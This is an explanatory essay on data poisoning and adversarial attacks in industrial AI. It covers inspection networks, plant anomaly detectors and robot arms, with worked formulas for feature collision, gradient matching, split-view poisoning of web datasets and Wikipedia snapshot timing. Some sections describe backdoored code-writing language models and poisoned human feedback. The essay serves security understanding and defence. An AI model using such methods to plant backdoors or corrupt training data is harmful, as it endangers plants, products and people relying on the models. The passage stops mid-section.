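# Data Poisoning and Adversarial Attacks as Near-Term Security Concerns in Industrial AI

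## What are data poisoning and adversarial examples?

Data poisoning and adversarial examples are two ways an attacker can make a machine-learning model fail. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed so that a model already in use gets it wrong. Using one is called an evasion attack. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies both, began outside industrial settings. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms, and to 2008, against spam filters.

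Industrial AI is machine learning used by firms in manufacturing, energy, process industries and logistics. They use it to inspect parts, make forecasts and detect attacks on their plants. Most of these systems predict or classify; those that generate text or images are newer and less common.

A factory that makes babies' soothers might photograph the upper part of each soother (the cherry) and use a neural network to sort the photographs into good and defective. Somebody with access to the training photographs could add pictures of cracked cherries, each with a small blue dot near the edge, and label them "good". The trained network will still reject ordinary cracked cherries, but it may also have learned that a blue dot means good. If so, cracked cherries with a blue dot will pass inspection.

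*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (Rožanec, Montini and colleagues, 2023) describes evasion attacks on a network built with images from Philips to inspect soother cherries. The researchers made small changes to the photographs that the finished network had to judge, and left the training photographs unchanged. The network's accuracy had been between 93% and 98%. Three of the four attack methods reduced it to below 30%, and the fourth reduced it to 84%. *Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* (2026) considers data poisoning of models that look for flaws in steel.

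### From photographs to a working model, and back again

To build the inspection network, engineers collect photographs from the cameras on the line, and perhaps from a supplier or a public dataset. People then label each photograph as good or defective. A training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The engineers test the network on photographs they held back from training, and if it scores well, they deploy it on the line. Some months later, a new lamp or a new batch of silicone changes how a good cherry looks, so they collect new photographs and retrain the network.

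Poisoning can occur during data collection, labelling, training or retraining. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, point out that collecting and labelling data in a controlled setting is slow and expensive, and that not every organisation can afford it. Some gather data from the internet, some download a pre-trained model and adjust it with their own data, and some pay an outside firm to do the training. In each case, someone outside the organisation controls part of the process. Evasion occurs during deployment and requires no access to the training data.

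Testing between training and deployment can miss the blue-dot rule. The photographs held back for testing show ordinary cherries with no blue dots, so a network that has learned the rule can still get an excellent score.

### Three things a poisoner might want

An availability attack makes the model perform worse overall. Cinà and colleagues call this "indiscriminate poisoning" and illustrate it with a classifier of dogs and parrots. The attacker swaps labels on some training pictures, which shifts the boundary between the two classes and raises the overall error rate. In the soother factory, good cherries would end up in the scrap bin and bad ones in the box. This would be a nuisance and possibly expensive, but a decent test should reveal the problem before deployment.

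In a targeted attack, the poisoner tries to make the model err on chosen inputs, such as the photograph of one particular cherry, while behaving normally on everything else. The attacker does nothing to that cherry when it reaches the camera, because the model has already learned the mistake from corrupted training data.

A backdoor is a more ambitious attack, which plants a behaviour that appears whenever the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The blue dot is a trigger, and any cracked cherry that carries one gets through. The attacker therefore also has to get the dot onto the cherry. Vassilev and colleagues observe that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. A defender can interfere at either point.

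A backdoor trigger can be an ordinary object. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial robot arms, a FANUC and an xArm, trained on recorded demonstrations. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the set, so that the arm would drop what it was lifting whenever a common workshop object was in the camera's view. Each arm performed two tasks, with ten runs of each task with the object in view and ten without. The attack worked in eight to ten of the ten runs with the object, and the arm did its job properly in eight to ten of the ten runs without it. The samples are small, and the reported results include no arm trained on clean demonstrations, so the claim that the poisoning did no harm to ordinary performance is less well supported than the claim that the backdoor worked.

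Anyone who looks through the folder marked "good" can discover the blue-dot attack, because the folder contains cracked cherries. In clean-label poisoning, every corrupted example has a label that looks correct, so a person checking the labels won't notice anything wrong.

### Writing down the threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For the soother factory it might read as follows.

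- Goal: cracked cherries with a blue dot pass inspection. The network judges all other cherries correctly, so that nobody goes looking for a problem.
- Knowledge: the attacker knows that a neural network sorts photographs of cherries into good and defective, but does not know its design or its internal numbers.
- Capability: the attacker works for the contractor that labels the photographs, and can add or relabel up to one in every hundred. An accomplice can mark cherries before they reach the camera. Neither of them can touch the test photographs, the training software or the camera.

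Against this attacker, the factory should spend its money on checking the contractor's work and keeping strangers away from the conveyor. An audit of the training software would find nothing.

Attacks are also classified by how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, while a black-box attacker can see only its outputs, for instance by submitting photographs and recording how the model classifies them. Vassilev and colleagues call everything in between "gray-box". They regard black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks as mainly useful for testing a system against the worst case. For industrial plants, however, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, deliberately assume an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, on the grounds that state-sponsored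 groups commonly attack such plants and can be expected to research their targets.

Published attacks are easy to misread without their threat models. In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) planted a backdoor in an image anomaly detector, a model that learns what normal pictures look like and raises an alarm at the rest. They put white squares in the corners of some normal pictures and kept the correct label, "normal". After training, abnormal pictures with the same squares could pass as normal. The attacker in *BadSAD* runs the entire training process and also rewrites the objective that the network optimises. Cheng and colleagues say that adding the squares does not ensure that the network learns the trigger. An outside firm that trains the network from start to finish could carry out this attack, but the labelling contractor in the soother factory could not. The pictures came from standard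 research collections of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects, and the attack may work differently on pictures of factory parts.

### What is different about a plant

Much of the industrial data that doesn't come from cameras comes from an industrial control system (ICS), the networked equipment that runs a physical process. Sensors measure things such as the water level in a tank. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small specialised computer near the machinery, reads the sensors and controls the pumps and valves. Engineers program and control the PLCs from a workstation elsewhere on the network, using supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software. A server called the historian records all the readings.

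A wrong answer in this setting can have physical consequences. Kravchik and colleagues give the example of an attacker who reports a low water level when the tank is full, causing it to overflow. In the soother example, a defective cherry that passes inspection can harm a baby.

Plant machinery and its communication protocols also often stay in service for decades. Kravchik and colleagues describe protocols designed without modern security features, devices with little spare computing power, and control loops that cannot wait for security software to finish its checks. If a protocol does not authenticate its messages, a controller cannot distinguish a forged reading from a real one. The forged reading then goes into the historian, and from there it may go into a training set.

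Plants produce normal readings all day, but labelled examples of attacks are scarce, and a plant that has never been attacked has none of its own. Engineers therefore often train anomaly detectors on normal data alone. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* that this makes poisoning awkward to deal with, because the detector learns only what normal operation looks like, not the boundary between normal operation and attack, and so treats anything that gets into its training data as normal.

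A model trained on a plant's normal readings goes out of date because those readings gradually change as pumps wear and raw materials vary. Engineers call this concept drift. Kravchik and colleagues cite earlier work on two datasets recorded at different times in the same test plant, where the drift was large enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless. They also mention an industrial boiler whose operators fed it in no standard way, so a model predicting its mass flow needed retraining. A firm therefore cannot avoid poisoning by training a model once under secure conditions. It has to collect new data, and anyone who controls a sensor by then can influence that data.

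### An attack is not a fault

In a plant, safety usually means protection against accidental faults, such as a worn bearing or a miscalibrated sensor, while security means protection against people who intend harm. People in industry often confuse the two, understandably, because faults and attacks can corrupt data in the same way.

Ozbek and colleagues describe how readings from a past attack can end up in an archive of normal operation when somebody forgets a label, marks the start and end of the event wrongly, or merges two files carelessly. A detector trained on that archive will tend to accept the attack as normal, whether or not anyone intended this. Vassilev and colleagues exclude ordinary design flaws, such as inaccuracy, from adversarial machine learning. This makes the taxonomy clean, but it is not much help to an engineer who has a bad detector and does not know which kind of problem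 caused it.

Some kinds of bad data do more damage than others. Ozbek and colleagues trained eleven types of detector on recordings from SWaT, a water-treatment test plant, and contaminated 1% to 10% of the training data. Attack readings labelled as normal did the most harm, while random noise added to normal readings did comparatively little. They tested only one strength of noise and warn that the result doesn't show a general immunity to it. Still, the result is roughly what one would expect, because random errors partly cancel, whereas mislabelled attack readings shift what the detector treats as normal towards the attacks it is supposed to catch.

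Intent matters most for protection. The usual safeguard against a faulty sensor is a second sensor, which works because two sensors seldom fail in the same way at the same time. However, Kravchik and colleagues note that redundant sensors tend to share a location and a level of protection, and often a supply chain, so an attacker who can corrupt one can corrupt all of them.

Safety monitors on robot arms have a similar gap. Some check that the arm stays within its limits on joint position, torque and force, and others raise an alarm when the scene in front of the arm looks unfamiliar. Zhang and colleagues argue that a backdoored arm can satisfy both kinds of monitor while it smoothly drops a workpiece or inserts a battery the wrong way round. They reason from how the monitors work and report no trial with one switched on. Their reasoning is persuasive, because a torque limit contains no information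 about which way round a battery goes.

The same confusion affects how firms read test scores. An accuracy of 98% on photographs held back from training measures how well the network handles ordinary cherries. It doesn't measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps working when someone is trying to make it fail.

In debates about AI, "safety" also often refers to long-term risks. These are harms that people expect mainly from more capable future systems, such as humans losing control of them. Critics call these risks speculative, but others dispute that description.

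## How does poisoned data change what a model learns?

Suppose the soother factory monitors the temperature of the cooling water leaving its moulding machine, normally 50 °C. A simple anomaly detector stores a centre, c, and raises an alarm when a reading is more than a distance r from c, where r is 5 degrees. Because the normal temperature drifts with the weather and the state of the pumps, the detector recalculates c after every batch of readings as the average of those that raised no alarm.

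An attacker would like the machine to run hot without anybody noticing. A single false reading of 65 achieves nothing, because it sets off the alarm and the detector leaves it out of the average. The attacker does better with readings of exactly c + r, the highest value the detector accepts. Let ε be the attacker's share of each batch, and suppose that every honest reading sits at the true mean μ, which is 50. The next centre is then the weighted average of the honest and the false readings:

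c_next = (1 − ε)μ + ε(c + r)

Subtracting c from both sides shows how far the centre moves in one round:

c_next − c = εr − (1 − ε)(c − μ)

The false readings push the centre up by εr every time. The honest readings pull it back, and their pull grows as the centre moves away from them. The centre stops where push and pull are equal:

c = μ + εr / (1 − ε)

| Attacker's share ε | Centre after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Final centre |
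|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.50 | 50.55 | 50.56 | 50.56 |
| 0.5 | 52.50 | 53.75 | 54.38 | 55.00 |
| 1 | 55.00 | 60.00 | 65.00 | no limit |

An attacker who controls half of the readings can raise the alarm threshold from 55 to 60 degrees. If the attacker controls a tenth of them, the threshold rises by about half a degree in the first round and barely rises after that.

The formula fails when the attacker supplies more than half the readings. At ε = 0.6 it predicts a final centre of 57.5, but the centre passes 55 in the third round. From then on, the detector rejects all the honest readings at 50 because they lie more than 5 degrees away. It averages only the false ones, so the centre climbs 5 degrees a round. But every honest reading now sets off the alarm, so someone should notice the problem.

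Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, proved the general version of this result, for detectors that track many measurements at once and update after every reading. Their detector keeps a fixed window of n readings. An attacker who supplies every reading moves the centre by 1/n of a radius each time, so a full window of false readings moves it by exactly one radius, as in the bottom row of the table. An attacker who supplies only a share ν of the readings can expect to move it by at most ν/(1 − ν) radii however long the attack lasts, which is the limit derived above with ν in place of ε.

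They first assume, as in the example, that the detector always accepts honest readings, an assumption they call artificial. They then drop it and add a safeguard: if the detector's false-alarm rate rises above α, it stops learning and returns to an earlier, safe state. The limit becomes (ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α)). For an attacker who controls a tenth of the readings (ν = 0.1) and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 0.5% (α = 0.005), the limit rises only from 0.111 radii to 0.117.

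An attacker needs more false readings if the detector never discards old ones. When the detector averages every reading it has received, each new reading moves the centre less than the one before, and i false readings move it by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii, where n is the number of readings it started with. To move the centre by three radii when n is 1,000, the attacker needs 3,000 readings against a detector with a fixed window and about 19,000 against one that keeps every reading. But a detector that keeps every reading can't follow concept drift, so a plant whose pumps wear out has to accept the weaker protection of a fixed window.

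Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on web traffic recorded at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, using 20 known types of web attack as the inputs the attacker wanted the detector to accept. They calculated that the attacker would need to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic, depending on the attack. For an attack with a calculated threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%. These shares are low because the web attacks already looked fairly normal to the detector, all lying within 0.18 radii of the boundary. A cap on how far the centre can move helps only if the attacker would have to move it further than the cap to get the harmful input accepted.

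A busy website has many honest visitors, so producing 15% of its traffic may be expensive for an attacker. But a plant may have only one thermometer on a pipe, and whoever controls it supplies all of the readings, so ε is 1 for that sensor and no limit applies.

Retraining a model on unvetted data from operation makes it vulnerable to poisoning. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) identifies models that update themselves, or that engineers retrain on data collected in use, as natural targets, especially if nobody labels the new data. Many plant detectors are updated in this way.

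### An optimisation problem inside another

The attacker in the example could work out the best false reading with school algebra, because the detector's training consists of taking an average. The same reasoning applies to any model, though the sums get harder. Write D for the clean training data, P for the poisoned examples and θ for the numbers that training adjusts. The learner picks the θ with the smallest training loss L, a measure of how badly the model fits its data. The attacker has a separate measure of failure, A, and chooses P to make it small:

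choose P to minimise A(θ*), where θ* is the θ that minimises L(θ; D and P together)

In the cooling water example, P is the set of false readings and θ is the centre c. L is the total squared distance from the centre to the accepted readings, which is smallest when the centre is their average. A is how far the harmful temperature still lies outside the accepted range. The threat model limits P, for instance by capping how many examples the attacker can add or requiring their labels to look right.

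Training sets the model's parameters θ by minimising the loss on data that includes the poisoned examples P, so the attacker can influence θ only through P. To choose P well, the attacker has to predict how the trained model would change if a poisoned example changed slightly.

This prediction is manageable for some older kinds of model, but it takes a great deal of computing for a deep neural network. Training sets the network's numbers, called weights, through a long series of small updates, each starting from the result of the one before. Changing one pixel in one training picture slightly changes every later update, so an exact calculation has to work backwards through the whole training run. The attacker would then need to repeat it after each adjustment to the poison. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) call this intractable in *Witches' Brew*. They estimate that MetaPoison, an earlier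 method that looks only a couple of updates ahead, takes about as much computing as 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. An epoch is one pass through the training data, and a small image classifier may need only a few dozen. Attacks on deep networks therefore rely on shortcuts instead of the full calculation.

### Flipped labels and injected examples

The oldest attacks add training examples that make the model worse, with or without false labels. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with over 700,000 downloads, without using false labels. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter every week or so on the mail it has received.

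SpamBayes scores each word by comparing how common it is in spam with how common it is in legitimate mail. A raw score of 0 indicates legitimate mail, and 1 indicates spam. If a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones, the word's raw score is about 0.09. Adding 101 spam messages that all contain "invoice" raises the score to 0.52. If those messages also contain a rarer word, one that occurred in five legitimate messages and no spam, that word's score rises from 0 to 0.95.

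Nelson and colleagues did this to nearly every word at once by filling each attack message with an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A list of 90,000 common words from internet newsgroups worked better because it included common slang and misspellings. With 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. This is technically clean-label poisoning, because the victim correctly labelled the attack messages as spam, although anyone who opened one would have seen that it was odd.

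The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. Nelson and colleagues point out that at 2% of the messages, the attack mail contained more than six times as many words as the original training set. SpamBayes learns from words, so even at 1% the attacker was supplying most of its training material. Published poisoning rates that count files can therefore be a poor guide to how much influence an attacker had.

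They also tried a narrower attack, in which a contractor wants a competitor's bid to land in the spam folder. The attacker guesses some of the words in the bid and sends spam full of them. With 300 such messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, the filter changed its verdict on 60% of the target emails. There were only 20 targets, so the percentage is rough.

In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) treated poisoning as the two-level problem described above. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. Only the examples at the margin or on the wrong side of it determine where the boundary goes, so one badly placed example can have a large effect. The boundary also shifts smoothly as that example moves, so an attacker can calculate the effect of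 a small change.

Biggio and colleagues took a picture of a handwritten 7, labelled it "1", and added it to a classifier's training set. They then altered its pixels slightly in whichever direction most increased the classifier's error on a separate set of pictures, updated the classifier, and repeated the process until the error stopped rising. The foot of the 7 gradually straightened until it resembled a 1. They did the same for 9 against 8 and 4 against 0. In the runs they show, one poisoned picture in a training set of about 100 raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label without changing the pixels did much less damage.

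The result depends on a tiny training set and an attacker who knows all of the training data. Biggio and colleagues admit that such knowledge is generally unrealistic, but suggest that a real attacker could substitute similar data. Their results also varied considerably from run to run. The experiment reasonably demonstrates that a carefully placed example does more harm than a random mistake, but it does not show that one bad photograph in a factory's archive of fifty thousand would matter.

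### Clean-label feature collision

An attacker who wants to cause one particular error using pictures whose labels will pass a check needs a different method. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes one that exploits how an image network represents pictures. Most of the network's layers turn a picture into a list of numbers called features, which record things like shapes and textures. The last layer draws a boundary through the space of features and classifies a picture by which side it falls on. A firm that adapts a downloaded network to its own pictures often keeps the feature layers fixed and trains only the last layer, a practice called transfer learning.

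Let t be the target, say a photograph of one cracked cherry, and let b be an ordinary photograph of a good cherry. Write f(x) for the features of a picture x. The attacker looks for a poisoned picture p that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the network's features for the picture p are close to those for the cracked cherry. The second is small when p looks to a person like the good cherry, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Anyone who labels p will call it "good", which is correct by eye. During training, the last layer has to put p on the "good" side of its boundary. The cracked cherry has almost the same features as p, so it tends to end up on the "good" side too. The cracked cherry's own photograph is never in the training set, so nothing in training corrects the mistake.

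Shafahi and colleagues tested whether adding one poisoned picture to a network's training set could make it misclassify a chosen target picture. The network distinguished dogs from fish and had 900 training pictures of each. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with a different target each time, and the network misclassified the target in every run. Its accuracy on the test pictures, originally 99.5%, fell by 0.2% on average and by 0.4% at worst.

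The paper attributes the attack's perfect success rate over more than a thousand trials to the last layer having more adjustable weights (2,048) than training examples (1,801). The layer could therefore fit every example, including the poisoned one, regardless of the others. According to the paper, such a success rate isn't generally possible in transfer learning.

The attack is much harder when the victim trains the whole network, because the feature layers also change and learn to move the poisoned picture back among the clean ones, leaving the target where it was. The decision boundary turned by 23 degrees on average in the transfer-learning runs but hardly moved in full training. Shafahi and colleagues had to use about 50 poisoned pictures and blend a faint copy of the target into each, and even then they reached success rates of at most 60%.

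The attacker also needs to know the victim's feature layers. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable against a white-box model but difficult when the victim uses a different feature extractor, because two images with matching features in one network may not match in another. This gives factories only limited protection, since many firms start from the same few public networks.

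### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that would still work after full training and require far less computation than MetaPoison. Their method targets the weight updates made during training. When a training algorithm processes an example, it calculates how to change each weight so that the network's answer moves closer to the label. Together, these changes form the negative of the gradient for that example, and the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly in that direction.

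If the attacker could add the photograph of the cracked cherry to the training set with the label "good", its gradient would teach the network the mistake directly. A person checking labels would catch it, however. So the attacker takes a number of honest photographs of good cherries and changes their pixels slightly until their combined gradient points the same way as the gradient of the forbidden example. The measure of mismatch is

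B = 1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

where g_target is the gradient of the mislabelled target and g_poison is the sum of the gradients of the poisoned pictures. B is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. As the network learns from what appear to be ordinary good cherries, each update also moves it towards accepting the cracked one. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two gradients stay aligned and the updates are small enough, ordinary training reduces the attacker's loss as well.

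Ideally the gradients would match at every stage of training, but nobody can arrange that in advance. Instead, the attack matches them for one fully trained network and relies on them also matching in the victim's network. Because of this shortcut, making the poison takes only about as much computing as one epoch of training. The attacker needs to know the design of the victim's network, but not its starting weights or the order in which it will train on the pictures.

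Geiping and colleagues used this method to attack ResNet-34, a standard image network, trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs. They altered 0.1% of the training pictures, changing each pixel value by less than 8 on a scale that runs to 255. They report that no earlier poisoning attack had caused an error chosen by the attacker in a modern network trained from scratch on the full ImageNet.

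### Backdoors

A backdoor requires none of this optimisation, because the attacker only has to supply a reliable pattern for the training algorithm to learn. In the blue-dot attack, the cracks in the poisoned pictures are like those in the rest of the training set, which are all labelled "defective". Only the dot sets the poisoned pictures apart, so the easiest way for training to reduce the loss on them is to give the dot a large weight in favour of "good".

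In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how a dishonest firm could sabotage a network it trains for a user. They built a network for reading handwritten digits, and then a more realistic one, that matched the best available networks on the user's training and validation images but failed on inputs the attacker had chosen.

*BadNets* has since become the standard method for experiments in which the attacker controls only the data. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) adds a white 3×3-pixel square to the bottom right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the eligible training images and changes their labels to one fixed class. It tests each network on both clean images and images with the square, and compares it with a network trained on clean data.

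### Why test accuracy misses them

Engineers who tested Biggio's poisoned SVM would have seen an error rate of 15% or more and looked for the cause. Feature collision, gradient matching and backdoors leave test accuracy almost unchanged, because it is an average over ordinary inputs, which these attacks barely affect.

If the factory tests its network on 1,000 photographs and a targeted attack has changed the answer for one photograph of a cherry, the score falls by at most 0.1 percentage points, and it doesn't fall at all unless that photograph is in the test set. Two training runs on the same unpoisoned data can easily differ by more. Testing on more ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal a backdoor, because they lack the trigger.

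The researchers can measure how well a backdoor works because they planted it and know what the trigger looks like, whereas a factory would have to guess the trigger. Poisoned examples can still leave traces in the data or inside the network, which a defender can look for before or during training.

### Do the old attacks survive realistic training?

Most of these results are between six and eighteen years old, and they come from work on spam, handwritten digits and photographs of animals. A recent re-examination of gradient matching provides mixed evidence about how reliable they are. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025, revised September 2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues argue that average success rates conceal large differences between targets.

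The experiment used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and let the attacker alter 1% of them. The attacker tried to make the network misclassify each of 100 test pictures of planes as each of the other nine classes, with eight networks trained per attempt. The attack succeeded 78.94% of the time on average, but it worked on all eight networks in 58.67% of the attempts and on less than 40% of them in another 17.44%.

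To find out which pictures resist the attack, the researchers trained 100 networks on clean data and recorded how often the networks classified each test picture correctly throughout training. A picture that networks get right early and consistently should lie far from any decision boundary and so be hard to push across one. The researchers then attacked the 50 most consistent and 50 least consistent pictures in every class, which took 72,000 runs. For planes, the attack succeeded in 47.28% of runs on consistent pictures and 93.83% of runs on inconsistent ones.

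Xu and colleagues conclude that the usual averages overstate the threat, because a serious evaluation should concentrate on the hardest targets. The hardest target is the attacker's worst case, so this is a slightly odd choice for a defender, whose worst case is the easiest target. Which figure matters to a factory depends on whether the attacker can choose the target. Someone who needs one specific part to pass inspection can't switch to an easier one, while someone content to get any defective part through will pick a borderline one and have a chance of success closer to 94%. Xu and colleagues do recognise the defender's side, and recommend extra protection, such as manual inspection, for the most vulnerable inputs.

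The effect was most striking with the pictures of planes. With pictures of dogs and the same 1% of altered data, the attack succeeded 96% of the time on the consistent pictures and 99% on the inconsistent ones. A large gap appeared only when the attacker altered less data. At 0.1%, or 50 pictures, the attack succeeded 26% of the time on the consistent pictures and 66% on the inconsistent ones.

The design of the network mattered too. Against VGG-13, gradient matching succeeded on the consistent pictures in only 9% or 22% of runs, depending on which wrong answer the attacker wanted, and a rival method called bullseye polytope failed on them every time. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection with 200 classes, consistency no longer predicted whether an attack would succeed. The attacks still worked between a quarter and nine-tenths of the time, with 0.05% of the data altered. Xu and colleagues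 suspect that the network had too few pictures per class to learn properly, so its answers during training were mostly noise. If they are right, a model trained on scarce data, such as a factory's few pictures of defects, may be easy to poison on inputs that its owner can't predict.

All of these figures assume an attacker who knows the clean training data, the network's design and the training procedure. Xu and colleagues chose this assumption to measure the strongest threat. They cite an earlier benchmark that compared poisoning attacks under the same conditions and found that attackers succeed far less often when they have to develop the attack on a substitute model.

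Feature collision and gradient matching would also be harder to carry out in a factory than in the experiments, where the network misclassifies the same image file that the attacker used to make the poison. On a production line, the attacker would have to predict what the camera will record, and a second photograph of the same cherry will differ in angle and lighting. The attack might survive small differences, but these experiments don't test that.

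Geiping and colleagues observe that a backdoor attacker must alter the input at the time of use but doesn't need to know in advance which picture it will be. An attacker who can mark a part, or leave a common object in view as in the robot-arm trial, has an easier job than one who must predict a photograph pixel by pixel.

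## Where can poisoned data enter an industrial training pipeline, and how much is enough?

Most of the attacks described so far start with poisoned examples already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) criticizes a vast research literature for making the same assumption and ignoring how the examples would get there. At an industrial firm, how they would get there depends on the model. A detector that watches a cooling circuit learns from the plant's own sensors, while a language model that answers maintenance questions has learned mostly from web pages that nobody at the firm has read.

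### Data from inside the plant

An attacker can corrupt a detector's training data at the sensors or in the historian. To send false readings, the attacker needs control of a sensor, a controller or some point on the network between them. A maintenance technician, an equipment supplier or an intruder on the control network might have that control. But the controller acts on these readings live and the operators see them, so somebody may notice that the screen shows 50 °C while a hand-held thermometer shows 60 °C.

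An attacker needs an account that can write to the historian's database to edit its old records. The edits don't affect the plant that day, and operators have little reason to look at old readings. The firm would probably discover the changes only by comparing the archive with a backup that the attacker couldn't reach.

Outside labellers don't have to break in, because the firm sends them the photographs and pays them for the labels. Suppose an inspector at the soother factory relabels a random 300 photographs from each batch the contractor returns. If 1% of the labels are false, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If 0.1% are false, the chance is only 26%. Even if the inspector finds one cracked cherry labelled "good", it looks like an honest mistake. Several such mistakes that all involve a blue dot would be more suspicious. A labeller who can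 only assign labels can't carry out clean-label poisoning, which requires changing the pictures.

Feedback can come from many more people. If a firm retrains its detector to treat readings from dismissed alarms as normal, anyone who can log in at an operator's station can train it to ignore certain readings by dismissing the alarms they trigger. Customers could do much the same to an inspection model that learns from complaints and returns. A log of who dismissed which alarm would show if one account dismisses far more than the others, but not whether the person using it is a saboteur or a tired operator.

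Language models have a similar weakness because developers often train them on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites earlier attacks that planted backdoors by corrupting this feedback.

### Public datasets

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with a caption for each. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, perhaps years later. Meanwhile, some of the domain names expire, and anyone can buy an expired name and put a different image at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the person downloading see different data.

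Carlini and colleagues studied ten such datasets. They calculated that for $60 an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which contain roughly 400 million and 700 million captioned pictures. To find out whether people still downloaded the datasets, they bought some of the expired domains, put no pictures on them and recorded the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs that somebody had already used the attack and found none.

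They then tested whether so little poison would be enough. On a private copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures to text. The attacker in this scenario can't change the captions, so the researchers replaced pictures whose captions already suited the attack. The model gave a chosen picture the intended wrong label 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

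Attackers can poison some text collections by timing their edits. Wikipedia publishes a snapshot twice a month, using a program that copies articles in a predictable order. An attacker who edits an article just before the program reaches it gets the edit into the snapshot, even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues used records of past edits to estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles this way, although they expect that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker below that figure.

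After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six of the picture datasets published a cryptographic hash for each picture. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and any change to the file produces a different one. Carlini and colleagues also added a hash check to the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. For Wikipedia, they recommended saving articles in a random order, or waiting before finalizing each snapshot so that moderators can correct it.

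Hash checks discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their originals, because websites resize and recompress pictures for harmless reasons. The check is also optional, and three datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes. A firm that downloads one of those would not notice if pictures had been changed, since it never saw the originals. A hash also doesn't help if the picture was already malicious when the maintainer collected it.

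### Models and updates from other organisations

A firm that downloads a finished model can be exposed to heavier poisoning than one that downloads data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a malicious model builder can poison the entire training set, while an outsider who slips examples into someone else's training set has to keep the poisoned share low to avoid alerting the builder. Most experiments assume a share of 5% or less.

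*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who takes an open language model that writes code, trains it further and uploads it to a public hub such as Hugging Face as a secure coding assistant. The layout of the developer's existing code triggers the attack. Programmers commonly use automatic formatting tools, each with its own conventions for spacing and line breaks, so a firm that has standardised on the tool the attacker chose supplies the trigger every time it uses the assistant.

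In the most successful case, a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) wrote code that failed to check its inputs properly in 95% of triggered cases. Its scores on two standard programming tests fell by less than 6%, and the attack remained effective against software that scans code for known weaknesses. Tran and colleagues used between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples for each type of weakness. An outsider would struggle to plant that many, but the attacker in this study runs the training. The study tested only Python code and weaknesses typical of web software, so the results are weak evidence about assistants that write code for a PLC.

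Uploading such a model takes little more than an account on the hub. A firm can check that the file it downloaded matches the one the publisher uploaded, but this check doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

Federated learning lets several sites train one model without sharing their data. Each site trains a copy on its own records and sends the changes in the weights to a coordinator, who averages them and returns the updated model. Manufacturers might choose this because their production data is confidential. For the same reason, the coordinator can't check a site's data for mislabeled examples, such as cracked cherries labeled "good".

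To poison the shared model, an attacker needs control of one site's training data or, better, its training computer. With ten equally weighted sites, whose changes are Δ₁ to Δ₁₀, each round of training gives:

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀) / 10

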